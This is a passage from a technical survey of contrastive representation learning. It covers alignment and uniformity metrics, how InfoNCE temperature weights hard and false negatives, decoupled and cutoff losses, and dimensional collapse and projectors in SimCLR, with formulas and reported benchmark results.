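The theorem assumes that negatives are independent random draws from the data, but each text batch consisted of 400 consecutive sentences. A sentence's negatives therefore came from the same stretch of text and probably often shared its topic.

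The other concerns the two networks, f and g. InfoNCE compares f's embedding of one sentence with g's embeddings of the others, so it pushes the outputs of f away from non-matching outputs of g. The uniformity loss spreads out f's embeddings and g's embeddings separately. Only the alignment loss connects the two networks, and it has no repulsive effect. Adding repulsion between the outputs of f and g could test whether its absence accounts for the gap.

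### How far the results extend

The networks were small, and the image encoders were tested on the same kinds of images they were trained on. The augmentations were standard for image classification, so invariance to the changes they made was likely to help.

The two metrics are better at separating failed encoders from good ones than at ranking the good ones. The STL-10 set includes encoders with accuracies near 20%, which makes a strong overall trend easier to obtain. The best weightings differ in accuracy by less than the 0.76 points between the two runs with identical settings.

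Embedding size had a larger effect than the choice of loss. With InfoNCE at τ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 30.66% in two dimensions to 71.93% in 16 and 76.66% in 128. An encoder trained with the separate losses reached 82.49% with 8,192 dimensions, higher than any result in the comparison table for STL-10. The larger embedding gave the linear classifier more features but did not improve the layer beneath it, fc7, where a probe gave 83.86% for that encoder and 84.43% for the best one with 128 dimensions.

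### Later uses of the two metrics

By 2026, alignment and uniformity had become common terms for describing embeddings, including outside image classification. *X-VORTEX* (Qu and Färber, 2026) cites them as theoretical background for contrastive training on laser scans of the turbulence behind aircraft.

*Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) evaluates text encoders with the alignment and uniformity losses but redefines a positive pair as any two texts of the same class. The alignment loss then measures how tightly each class clusters, and computing it requires labels.

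This change makes the metrics conflict more. Perfect alignment would put each class at a single point. With two equally common classes, the uniformity loss could go no lower than −0.69, which it reaches when the two points are opposite each other. With ten classes the limit is about −2.2, well above the −3.94 that a uniform distribution reaches in 128 dimensions. A good classifier may therefore have a poor uniformity loss, and results that use class labels are not comparable with those of Wang and Isola.

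### When a rising alignment loss accompanies improvement

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They train by restoring noisy images, with no term that pulls two views together, but their internal features are useful for classification. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, tracked these features while a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. The generated images improved steadily according to the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Yet the alignment loss rose throughout, which would normally indicate worse features.

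To explain this, Li and colleagues split the feature vector of each view into two parts. The *invariant* part, s, is the average over all augmented and noisy versions of the image. The *residual*, ξ, is whatever is particular to one view. Two views of an image share the same s, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$h_1-h_2 = (s+\xi_1)-(s+\xi_2) = \xi_1-\xi_2$$

With α = 2, the alignment loss is therefore twice the total variance of the residuals. It does not measure how far apart different images are.

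Suppose that during training the invariant variance grows from 3 to 12 and the residual variance from 1 to 1.5. The alignment loss rises from 2 to 3, but the residual's share of the total variance falls from 25% to 11%, so the views have moved closer together relative to the distances between images. Li and colleagues observed this kind of growth on the full dataset, where the invariant variance kept rising while the residual variance rose only mildly.

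The problem is most obvious when features have no fixed length. Doubling every vector multiplies the alignment loss by four without changing which images are neighbours. It also lowers the uniformity loss, which can then fall below its limit on the sphere. Wang and Isola avoided this by normalizing embeddings before computing the metrics, even for text encoders trained without normalization.

Normalization removes the effect of the embeddings' length, but their total variance can still change. The total variance of unit vectors is one minus the squared length of their mean. If the embeddings initially point in similar directions, their variance is small, and it grows as they spread over the sphere. For example, the total variance might rise from 0.2 to 1 while the residual's share falls from 50% to 20%. The alignment loss would then double from 0.2 to 0.4. Li and colleagues normalized the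 features before measuring their variances and still found that the total grew.

A simple correction is to divide the alignment loss by the average squared distance between random embeddings. This gives D₊/D, the ratio that also determines whether a nearly collapsed encoder can escape. The ratio equals the residual's share of the total variance and does not change when the vectors are scaled.

Li and colleagues use a finer measure, the *invariant contamination ratio*, because a single share can hide large differences between directions. They find the directions in which the invariant variance is largest relative to the residual variance, average the ratios λᵢ over all d directions, and compute

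$$\text{ICR} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i}$$

A lower ICR is better. Suppose two directions each have an invariant variance of 1, and their residual variances are 0.01 and 1.99. Residual variance is 50% of the total, but the ICR is only about 0.02 because one direction has almost no residual variance, and a linear classifier could rely on that direction.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a linear classifier was most accurate at the noise levels with the lowest ICR. Classifier accuracy is more direct evidence about the features than the Fréchet distance, which measures only the quality of generated images.

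In contrast, the ICR of a model trained on just 4,096 CIFAR-10 images fell at first and then rose. The model began to reproduce individual training images only after this turning point. By then, the invariant variance had levelled off, but the residual variance kept growing. The residual variance also grew on the full dataset, so a rising alignment loss could not have shown whether a model was improving or starting to memorize.

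## How temperature sets which negatives are pushed hardest

The STL-10 encoders showed how heavily InfoNCE depends on its temperature. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) explains this sensitivity through the gradient of the loss. The temperature determines how the loss divides repulsion among the negatives, and the negatives nearest the anchor are often images of the same kind of thing as the anchor.

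### The gradient with respect to each similarity

Write s₊ for the similarity between the anchor and its positive, and s₁, …, s_K for its similarities to the negatives. InfoNCE is then

$$L = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\left(e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}\right)$$

Let P₊ and P_j be the softmax shares of the positive and of negative j. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-P_+}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{P_j}{\tau}$$

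Gradient descent therefore raises s₊ and lowers every s_j. Since all the shares add up to one, 1 − P₊ is the sum of the P_j, so the pull equals the total push at every temperature, as it did in the earlier example. What the temperature changes is the fraction of the push that each negative receives:

$$r_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

With three negatives, the fractions are:

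| Similarity to anchor | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.67% | 75.0% | 47.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | 19.8% | 31.6% |
| 0 | 0.001% | 5.2% | 21.2% |

In practice, an anchor has thousands of negatives, most of them far from it, which makes the contrast much greater. If one negative has similarity 0.8 and 1,000 others have similarity 0, the near one receives 98.9% of the push at τ = 0.07 and only 0.2% at τ = 1. Negatives that are very similar to the anchor are called *hard negatives* because they are hard to distinguish from the positive.

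### The two limits

As τ approaches 0, the largest exponential dominates the sum, and the loss approaches

$$L \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max}-s_+,\,0)$$

where s_max is the similarity of the nearest negative. Only that negative receives a push, and the push stops once the positive is closer. Wang and Liu trained a network on this expression directly, and it learned nothing useful. A likely reason is that a collapsed encoder has s_max = s₊ = 1, which gives a loss of 0, the minimum.

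As τ grows, e^{s/τ} approaches 1 + s/τ, and the loss approaches

$$L \approx \log(K+1) + \frac{K}{(K+1)\,\tau}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j - s_+\right)$$

Every negative now receives the same push, wherever it is. The repulsive part is just an average dot product, which in the earlier four-point example was the same for even spacing and for two opposite clusters.

### One parameter with two jobs

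Lowering the temperature both shortens the range of the repulsion and gives alignment more weight. In the limit of many negatives, the average squared distance between positives has a weight of 1/(2τ), which is also the t of the Gaussian potential in the uniformity term. InfoNCE therefore behaves much like a sum of separate alignment and uniformity losses in which the alignment weight always equals t. Both are 7.1 at τ = 0.07 and 1 at τ = 0.5.

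With separate losses, researchers can set the strength and range of the repulsion independently. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *MVEB* that InfoNCE's double use of τ limits how well it balances alignment and uniformity. Their loss rewards the similarity of positives and, with a weight β, the entropy of the embeddings. The range of the repulsion depends on a separate bandwidth, which they set to the median cosine distance in each batch. With two views per image, the method reached 74.6% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. However, it also uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as does BYOL, which reached 74.3%.

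InfoNCE's temperature ties the weight ratio to t, which may do little harm in some cases. Wang and Isola's best ImageNet-100 encoder trained with separate losses used a weight ratio of 3 and t = 3, the same combination as InfoNCE at τ = 0.17.

Wang and Liu found that positives were less similar at low temperatures, even though the alignment weight is larger there. One possible reason is that the gradient pulling on a positive shrinks as its softmax share approaches one. With a positive at similarity 0.8 and a single negative at 0.4, the pull is 0.40 at τ = 1 but only 0.05 at τ = 0.07. Wang and Liu's explanation is that the hardest negatives often resemble the anchor's own augmented views, so pushing them away conflicts with alignment.

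### Uniformity against tolerance

Wang and Liu define *tolerance* as the average cosine similarity between embeddings of images in the same class. They use labels only to measure it, not in training. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-100. They report uniformity with its sign reversed, so higher values mean more uniform embeddings.

| τ | Linear probe accuracy | Uniformity | Tolerance |
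|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.53% | 3.917 | 0.093 |
| 0.3 | 75.10% | 3.693 | 0.380 |
| 0.7 | 69.03% | 3.323 | 0.427 |
| 1.0 | 63.57% | 3.08 | 0.456 |

At τ = 0.07, the embeddings cover the sphere almost evenly, but images of the same class are hardly closer than perpendicular. At higher temperatures classes are more compact, but the embeddings as a whole crowd together. Wang and Liu call this the *uniformity-tolerance dilemma*. In their full set of twelve temperatures, accuracy peaked at 75.41% for τ = 0.2 and fell to 63.91% at τ = 0.05. (Their supplement gives 65.49% instead of 63.57% at τ = 1.0, which does not affect the pattern.)

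A useful encoder keeps samples of the same class close together and separates different classes. High tolerance alone is not enough, since a collapsed encoder has a tolerance of 1.

The size of the effect depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, raising τ from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered performance by only 1.6 points. In *Learning by Shifting* (2026), which trains encoders on time series, linear probe accuracy varied by less than half a point between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1.0.

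### Why near negatives often share the anchor's class

A *false negative* is a negative with the same content as the anchor, such as another photograph of the same breed of dog. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that false negatives are likely in large batches and narrow domains. With 100 equally common classes, each random negative has a 1% chance of belonging to the anchor's class, so 100 random negatives have a 63% chance of including at least one false negative.

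A low temperature concentrates repulsion on the negatives nearest the anchor, which is where false negatives gather. Strong augmentation removes much of what distinguishes two photographs of similar dogs, such as colour and framing, and convolutional networks tend to give similar outputs for similar shapes and textures. Wang and Liu credit this combination of augmentation and network for the semantic structure of the embeddings, since the loss itself would be unchanged if two images swapped embeddings.

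In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) trained a network with InfoNCE on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and looked up each test image's nearest neighbour. The neighbour belonged to the same class as the image 17.29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a random image. A low temperature therefore pushes hardest on the negatives most likely to be false, although most nearest neighbours in this dataset were still true negatives.

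### Pushing the nearest negatives equally

Wang and Liu also trained encoders on the equal-push loss, which is the high-temperature limit without its factor of 1/τ. The ImageNet-100 encoder reached only 48.09% accuracy. Its uniformity was 1.742, little better than the 1.58 of an even spread around a circle, and its tolerance was 0.528, higher than that of any InfoNCE encoder in the table.

They then restricted the equal push to the 4,095 stored embeddings nearest the anchor, about 3.4% of the total. Accuracy rose to 74.31%, about a point below the best InfoNCE result, with no softmax over the negatives and no temperature. This is good evidence that InfoNCE works largely because it concentrates on near negatives, and that the exponential is only one way to do so. Applying the ordinary softmax to the same nearest negatives also made the temperature matter much less, raising accuracy at τ =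 1.0 from 63.57% to 74.28%.

The results for the restricted equal push are harder to reconcile with the idea that low temperatures perform badly because their tolerance is low. On ImageNet-100, the restricted loss had a tolerance of only 0.157 and the same uniformity as InfoNCE at τ = 0.07 (3.917), yet it was 2.8 points more accurate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so all 4,095 nearest negatives could share the anchor's class. The restricted loss still reached 84.84% there, against 79.75% for InfoNCE at τ = 0.07, even though its tolerance was lower (0.030 against 0.04).

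Wang and Liu point out that the restricted loss also lowers similarity between different classes, so a class can remain distinct even when its members are far apart. How concentrated the push is probably matters too. At τ = 0.07, a single false negative can receive nearly all of the push, while under the restricted loss each negative receives 1/4,095 of it.

Low temperatures can also reduce accuracy when there are no false negatives. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) used a contrastive loss that treats images with the same label as positives. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose steadily with temperature, from 24.01% at τ = 0.05 to 33.91% at τ = 1.0. The paper suggests that low temperatures squeezed the classes into too few dimensions. These networks were small students of a larger model, so the result may not apply to ordinary self-supervised training.

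### Changing the temperature during training

Near neighbours are more likely to be false negatives late in training, when the encoder has learned to recognize similar content. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, therefore raise the temperature as alignment improves:

$$\tau = \tau_0\left[1+\alpha(A-A_0)\right]$$

Here A is the average similarity of the positive pairs in the current batch, and τ₀, α and A₀ are constants. With τ₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and A₀ = 0.2, the temperature rises from 0.10 to 0.13 as A goes from 0.2 to 0.8.

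On ImageNet, this rule alone raised accuracy from 64.0% to 64.9%. On ImageNet-100, adding it to a version of the loss with reweighted gradients raised accuracy from 77.32% to 78.28%. The ImageNet-100 baseline used a fixed temperature of 0.1, whereas the adaptive temperature was higher for most of training. Wang and Liu gained 0.8 points on the same dataset by raising a fixed temperature from 0.1 to 0.2, so adaptation may not explain the whole improvement.

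Other papers differ on which way the temperature should move. *TeMo* (2026), a method for multimodal data, also starts low and later raises the temperature for similar pairs. *Learning Time-Series Representations by Hierarchical Uniformity-Tolerance Latent Balancing* (2025) alternates between high and low temperatures. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (Chaudhry, 2026) analyses a schedule that starts high and cools. It treats embeddings as points moved by the gradient and by random noise that weakens as the temperature falls. If 1/τ grows slowly enough, in proportion to the logarithm of time, the points reach a global minimum of the τ → 0 loss with probability approaching one. Faster cooling can trap them in a worse arrangement.

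This guarantee is of limited practical use. A logarithmic schedule that reached τ = 0.5 after 100 steps would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps to reach 0.07, and Chaudhry acknowledges that much faster schedules work well in practice. A global minimum of the limiting loss also only requires each view to be at least as close to its partner as to any other view, which does little to ensure that the embeddings are useful.

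*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) instead removes the temperature τ from InfoNCE and reports both better performance and less tuning.

### Leaving out suspected false negatives

A higher temperature weakens the push on all near negatives, whether true or false. Some methods try to identify the false ones instead. *RzenEmbed* (2025) removes a negative from the denominator if its similarity to the positive exceeds a fixed threshold. *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) describes several alternatives, such as clustering the images and treating each cluster as a provisional class.

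True hard negatives are also similar to the anchor, and they are the most useful negatives for training. If a method uses the encoder's own similarities to choose which negatives to remove, the encoder's mistakes can persist, because the loss would never push apart two different diseases that look alike to the encoder. Information from outside the images can help. *SCCL-DT* (2026), which concerns chest X-rays, describes methods that use medical knowledge or radiology reports to distinguish false negatives from true hard negatives. Its own method removes suspected false negatives without turning them into positives, which limits the damage from a wrong guess.

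### Decoupled contrastive learning

Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, address a different problem in the gradient. The direction in which InfoNCE moves the anchor z is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{1-P_+}{\tau}\left(z^+-\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_j n_j\right)$$

The factor 1 − P₊ multiplies both the pull and the push. When the positive is easy to identify, the factor is small, so the anchor receives little gradient even from informative negatives. Small batches shrink the factor further because they supply fewer negatives. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9, all the negatives have similarity 0, and τ = 0.1. The factor is then 0.06 with the 510 negatives from a batch of 256 images, compared with 0.67 with 16,382 negatives.

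Removing the positive from the denominator eliminates the factor:

$$L_{DC} = -\frac{s_+}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}$$

As τ approaches 0, this loss approaches (s_max − s₊)/τ, which can be negative. The loss therefore keeps pulling the positive in even after it is closer to the anchor than the nearest negative is, and a collapsed encoder no longer minimizes it.

Yeh and colleagues compared the two losses on ImageNet with 200 epochs of training:

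| Batch size | SimCLR | SimCLR with decoupled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56.8% | 61.5% |
| 256 | 61.8% | 65.9% |
| 512 | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| 1,024 | 65.1% | 66.1% |

The gain shrinks with larger batches, as the explanation predicts. The paper's headline result of 68.2% at a batch size of 256 also depends on a tuned temperature and learning rate and stronger augmentation. Huang and colleagues confirmed the role of the factor by dividing it out of the InfoNCE gradient while leaving the positive in the denominator. This gave 77.32% on ImageNet-100, compared with 77.38% for the decoupled loss and 75.54% for ordinary InfoNCE.

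Decoupling also helps explain why low temperatures reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour classification accuracy at eleven temperatures. Both losses did best at τ = 0.2, with 89.5% for SimCLR and 90.8% for the decoupled version. At τ = 0.07, SimCLR's accuracy was 5.9 points lower and the decoupled version's 2.5 points lower. For any arrangement of embeddings, both losses divide the push among the negatives, including false negatives, in the same proportions. More than half of SimCLR's drop in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shrinking gradient rather than from how the push is divided.

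Like the limit of InfoNCE, the decoupled loss takes a logarithm for each anchor before averaging. The uniformity loss averages before taking the logarithm, so one very close pair can dominate its gradient. On STL-10, training with the decoupled loss gave higher accuracy than training with the separate alignment and uniformity losses, by 1.2 points at batch size 768 and 2.1 points at batch size 32.

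### Correcting the softmax for the hardest negatives

Erol and colleagues question the softmax's exponential weighting. A softmax compares candidates by the difference between their similarities, so a step from 0.90 to 0.98 counts the same as a step from 0.10 to 0.18. But cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and the first step closes four fifths of the gap to 1. Their method, WEINCE, blends the usual s/τ with −β log(1 − s), which depends on that gap. At τ = 0.5, an ordinary softmax pushes a negative at 0.98 1.17 times as hard as one at 0.90, while the new term alone, with β = 1, would push it five times as hard. The method estimates β and the blend separately for each anchor and stays close to InfoNCE when no negative is near 1.

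With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 51.15% to 55.97%. Most other gains were smaller, and one of the nine comparisons showed a slight loss. All these image experiments used τ = 0.5, which is above the best values Wang and Liu found, so a lower temperature might have achieved part of the gain. A separate test suggests it would not have achieved all of it. On frozen encoders, Erol and colleagues compared an ordinary softmax at its best-fitting temperature with a fitted blend, which gave the true positive a probability 1.25 to 1.43 times as high on average.

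### Repulsion with a cutoff

InfoNCE pushes every negative away at least slightly at any positive temperature. CLAMP, the method introduced in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (Zhang, Heeger and Martiniani, 2025), instead stops the repulsion completely beyond a certain distance, so that similar images can remain neighbours. It borrows from the physics of packed particles.

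CLAMP makes several views of each image and treats their embeddings as a cloud. The cloud has a centre, Z_i, and a radius, r_i, proportional to the spread of the views. Two clouds repel only if they overlap:

$$E_{ij} = \begin{cases}\left(1-\dfrac{\|Z_i-Z_j\|}{r_i+r_j}\right)^2 & \text{if } \|Z_i-Z_j\| < r_i+r_j\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the energies of all pairs. Suppose two clouds each have a radius of 0.3 and centres 0.4 apart. Their energy is (1 − 0.4/0.6)², or 0.11. It falls to zero if the centres move to 0.6 apart or both radii shrink to 0.2. Shrinking a cloud brings the views of an image together, so the same term produces both alignment and repulsion. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) had earlier combined the two similarly by repelling only the average embeddings of each image's views.

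On CIFAR-10, the clouds formed distinct groups by class even though they only repelled one another. With four views per image, CLAMP reached 83.96% on ImageNet-100, compared with 79.64% for SimCLR and 82.88% for MMCR, another method based on clouds of views. On the full ImageNet it reached 69.16%, ahead of SimCLR at 66.5% but behind MMCR at 71.5% and SwAV, a clustering method, at 72.1%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the cutoff, because SimCLR normally uses two views rather than four, and Zhang and colleagues took the competing results from other papers, some of which used a smaller encoder on ImageNet-100.

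## Dimensions lost in SimCLR despite the repulsion

The temperature and the choice of negatives determine how hard a loss pushes each pair of embeddings apart, but not how many dimensions the embeddings use. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a two-layer projector and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. Some of the 128 singular values had dropped to zero, although each training step pushed every embedding away from thousands of others.

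The repulsion between two embeddings acts along the line that joins them, so it can't push embeddings that lie in a plane out of that plane. Repulsion can therefore even out the embeddings within a subspace without enlarging the subspace. This doesn't explain how they come to lie in a subspace, since a randomly initialized network usually gives them at least some variance in every direction. Jing and colleagues found two causes in networks simple enough to solve by hand.

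### Augmentation stronger than the data

The simplest network is a single linear layer, z = Wx, where W is the weight matrix and x is the input. The augmentation adds random noise to x to produce the positive x′. The loss is InfoNCE with −‖z − z′‖²/2 as the similarity and no normalization.

Let P_ij be the softmax share of negative j when image i is the anchor, and P_ii the share of the positive. As before, the pull on a positive pair is proportional to 1 − P_ii and the push on a negative to P_ij. With infinitely small gradient steps, the weights change according to

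$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^T - \sum_i (1-P_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^T$$

The first sum, from the repulsion, is a weighted covariance of the data, and the second, from the attraction, is a weighted covariance of the augmentation noise. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)e^{Xt}, so the weights grow exponentially along directions where the data covariance is larger and shrink exponentially where the augmentation covariance is larger.

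Suppose the input has two coordinates, one for shape and one for tint. The weighted data covariance is 1 for each, while the augmentation covariance is 0.2 for shape and 1.5 for tint. X then has diagonal entries 0.8 and −0.5. If W starts as the identity matrix, by t = 5 the weight on shape has grown to e⁴, or 54.6, and the weight on tint has shrunk to e^{−2.5}, or 0.08, so the embeddings lie almost on a line.

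Alignment is meant to cause part of this collapse. In the example, tint differs more between two views of one photograph than between two photographs, so it is of little use for telling which views come from the same photograph. Losing this dimension matters only if a later task depends on tint. The earlier calculation of when a nearly collapsed encoder can escape compared the same two quantities, but averaged over all directions. X compares them in each direction separately, so an encoder can escape complete collapse and still lose some dimensions.

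Jing and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with 16 input dimensions, adding noise to only eight of them. Strong noise drove some singular values of W towards zero.

### Weak directions that do not catch up

When the augmentation is weak, X has only positive eigenvalues and a single layer keeps all its dimensions, but deeper networks still lose some. To see why, Jing and colleagues added a second linear layer, so that z = W₂W₁x.

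The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. Jing and colleagues proved that, as training continues, the two layers align: the direction that W₁ stretches most becomes the one that W₂ stretches most, and so on down the list. (The proof assumes that no two singular values of a layer are equal.) Each direction then has one strength in the first layer, a, and one in the second, b. They evolve as

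$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,b^2\,x, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b\,a^2\,x$$

where x is the positive amount by which the data covariance exceeds the augmentation covariance in that direction. If a and b start out equal, this becomes da/dt = xa³, so doubling the strength of a direction quadruples its relative growth rate.

The table compares two directions with x = 1, one starting at a = b = 0.5 and the other at a = b = 0.1. It shows the product ab, the strength of the whole network along each direction.

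| Time | Strong direction | Weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0100 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0102 | 49 |
| 1.9 | 5.00 | 0.0104 | 481 |

The data affect both directions equally, so the gap comes entirely from the random starting weights. In a one-layer network with starting strengths of 0.25 and 0.01, both strengths would grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio would stay at 25.

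The weak direction never shrinks, but its share of the total variance does, and normalization in SimCLR preserves only relative size. Growth may also stop before the weak direction becomes large, because as the network learns to identify the positives, P_ii approaches 1 and both sums in X approach zero. In further simulations by Jing and colleagues, adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, and inserting ReLU, a common nonlinearity, between the layers had little effect.

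### What the projector does to the spectrum

Practitioners discard SimCLR's 128-dimensional embedding after training, so the collapse would matter little if it affected only the embedding. Jing and colleagues therefore compared the 2,048-dimensional representations of two SimCLR encoders, one trained with a projector and one without. Many dimensions of the representation collapsed in the encoder trained without a projector, but not in the other.

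*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) plots the singular values for the last two stages of the encoder on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Removing the projector made the final stage's singular values fall sharply but hardly changed those of the stage before it. The collapse thus seems to occur mainly in whichever layer feeds the loss, and a projector puts a layer there that can be discarded after training.

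The two-layer theory also predicts that a *linear* projector should only need to keep some coordinates and delete the rest. The encoder's last layer rotates into alignment with the projector, so the projector's own rotation should be redundant and only its singular values should matter. Training would make many of those relatively insignificant anyway, so they could be set to zero from the start. Jing and colleagues built DirectCLR to test the theory. It has no projector and computes InfoNCE on a fixed subset of the representation's coordinates, but later tasks use all 2,048.

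They trained each variant on ImageNet for 100 epochs:

| Projector | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, all singular values fixed at 1 | 52.2% |
| Linear, trainable, diagonal | 60.2% |
| Linear, trainable | 61.1% |
| Linear, fixed, low rank | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (fixed, diagonal, low rank) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer, nonlinear | 66.5% |

The results fit the predictions well. A projector that can only rotate barely improves accuracy, and restricting a trainable linear projector to a diagonal matrix lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. DirectCLR's lead over the trainable linear projector is less certain, because Jing and colleagues tuned the number of coordinates on ImageNet accuracy.

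The coordinates that DirectCLR leaves out of the loss are the valuable ones, since a probe on the subset that enters the loss reached only 47.9% accuracy. The omitted coordinates are trained indirectly, through a *residual connection* that adds the input of the encoder's last block to its output. Gradients from the subset pass back through the block and train all the channels of its input, which the connection then carries into the full representation. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the last block is in effect a nonlinear projector.

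DirectCLR did less well when Manna and colleagues tested it on smaller images. On CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 52.8% without a projector, 53.2% with DirectCLR and 56.3% with an ordinary projector. DirectCLR closed about a ninth of the gap between using no projector and using an ordinary one, compared with three quarters on ImageNet.

Manna and colleagues also tried to protect the last layer directly by penalizing its weight matrix for departing from orthogonality. Without a projector, the penalty raised the singular values of the representation across all dimensions, but CIFAR-100 accuracy rose only to 53.1%, and ImageNet-100 accuracy rose from 45.82% to 46.82%. If lost dimensions were the main reason accuracy is lower without a projector, the penalty should have raised it more. The rest of the projector's benefit may come, as Chen and colleagues suspected, from its removing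 information about the augmentations so that the representation does not have to.

### From linear layers to deep networks

The linear results depend on assumptions that SimCLR violates. Its embeddings have unit length, its augmentations crop and recolour images instead of adding noise, and X changes throughout training. Nonlinear networks can also recognize an object despite changes that would overwhelm a linear layer, so an augmentation that is strong for one network may be weak for another. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector works.

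Their ImageNet experiments varied the projector but not the augmentation or the depth of the encoder. The results therefore support the account of how adjacent layers interact, but they don't show how much each cause contributes to the zeros in SimCLR's spectrum. These contributions cannot be inferred from the spectrum either. Manna and colleagues show that a near-zero singular value can result from small weights in the last layer, a mismatch between neighbouring layers, or inputs that already lack variance in the relevant direction.

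### Why the uniformity loss hardly changes

Confining uniform embeddings to 64 of 128 dimensions raises their uniformity loss only from −3.94 to −3.88. The typical size of the cosine between two embeddings grows from 0.088 to 0.125, which raises the average potential by about 6%. Confining them to 16 dimensions would still raise the loss only to −3.51.

By the same arithmetic, the network gains little from using the missing dimensions. At τ = 0.25, which corresponds to t = 2, going from 64 to 128 dimensions lowers the repulsive term of InfoNCE's limit by only 0.06. At τ = 0.07 the reduction is about 0.77, because a sharper potential depends more on the few pairs that are close.

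Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, propose four requirements for a measure of uniformity:

- Reordering the samples should not change it.
- Duplicating every sample should not change it.
- Copying every coordinate, which adds only redundancy, should make it worse.
- Appending coordinates that are always zero should make it worse.

The uniformity loss meets only the first. Appending zeros leaves every distance unchanged, so the loss stays the same. Copying coordinates lengthens all the distances, which improves the loss. The failure on duplicated samples is less serious, because it arises when the average leaves out the pairs of a point with itself and disappears when they are included.

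### A metric based on the covariance matrix

Fang and colleagues instead measure how far the embeddings are from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/m in each of the m dimensions. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a uniform distribution on the sphere has nearly this distribution. Their measure is the *quadratic Wasserstein distance*, which is based on the average squared distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Treating the embeddings as normally distributed too, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, gives a closed formula:

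$$W_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + 1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \frac{2}{\sqrt m}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})}$$

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance, and tr(Σ^{1/2}) is the sum of the standard deviations along the perpendicular directions fitted to the embeddings. For unit vectors, ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ) = 1, so only the last term can vary. It is largest when all the standard deviations are equal, which makes W₂ zero. Embeddings spread evenly over k of the m dimensions have

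$$W_2 = \sqrt{2-2\sqrt{k/m}}$$

W₂ is 0.77 when representations spread evenly over half the dimensions, whatever the total number m, and 1.41 when they collapse completely. The metric meets all four requirements. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR and Zero-CL, a method that explicitly removes correlations, had similar uniformity losses (−3.75 and −3.94) but different W₂ values (1.04 and 0.15). An even spread over about a fifth of the dimensions would also give a W₂ of 1.04.

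W₂ has a closed formula, but it depends only on the mean and the covariance, so it and the uniformity loss detect different failures. For example, W₂ is 0 both for four clusters spaced equally around a circle and for an even spread around the whole circle, while the uniformity loss is −1.35 for the clusters and −1.58 for the even spread.

Fang and colleagues also added W₂ as an extra loss to four existing methods. On CIFAR-100 the changes were:

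| Method | Linear probe accuracy | W₂ | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 60.27% → 63.68% | 1.07 → 0.28 | 0.46 → 0.66 |
| BYOL | 63.66% → 65.16% | 1.20 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.69 |
| Barlow Twins | 68.19% → 68.47% | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Zero-CL | 68.50% → 68.55% | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

The extra loss eliminated the collapsed dimensions in MoCo v2 and BYOL. Barlow Twins and Zero-CL already penalize correlated coordinates and had little to gain, and their improvements are small enough to be chance. Adding the ordinary uniformity loss to MoCo v2 raised accuracy by only 0.94 points. (For BYOL the two additions are not comparable, because the version with the uniformity loss had no predictor.)

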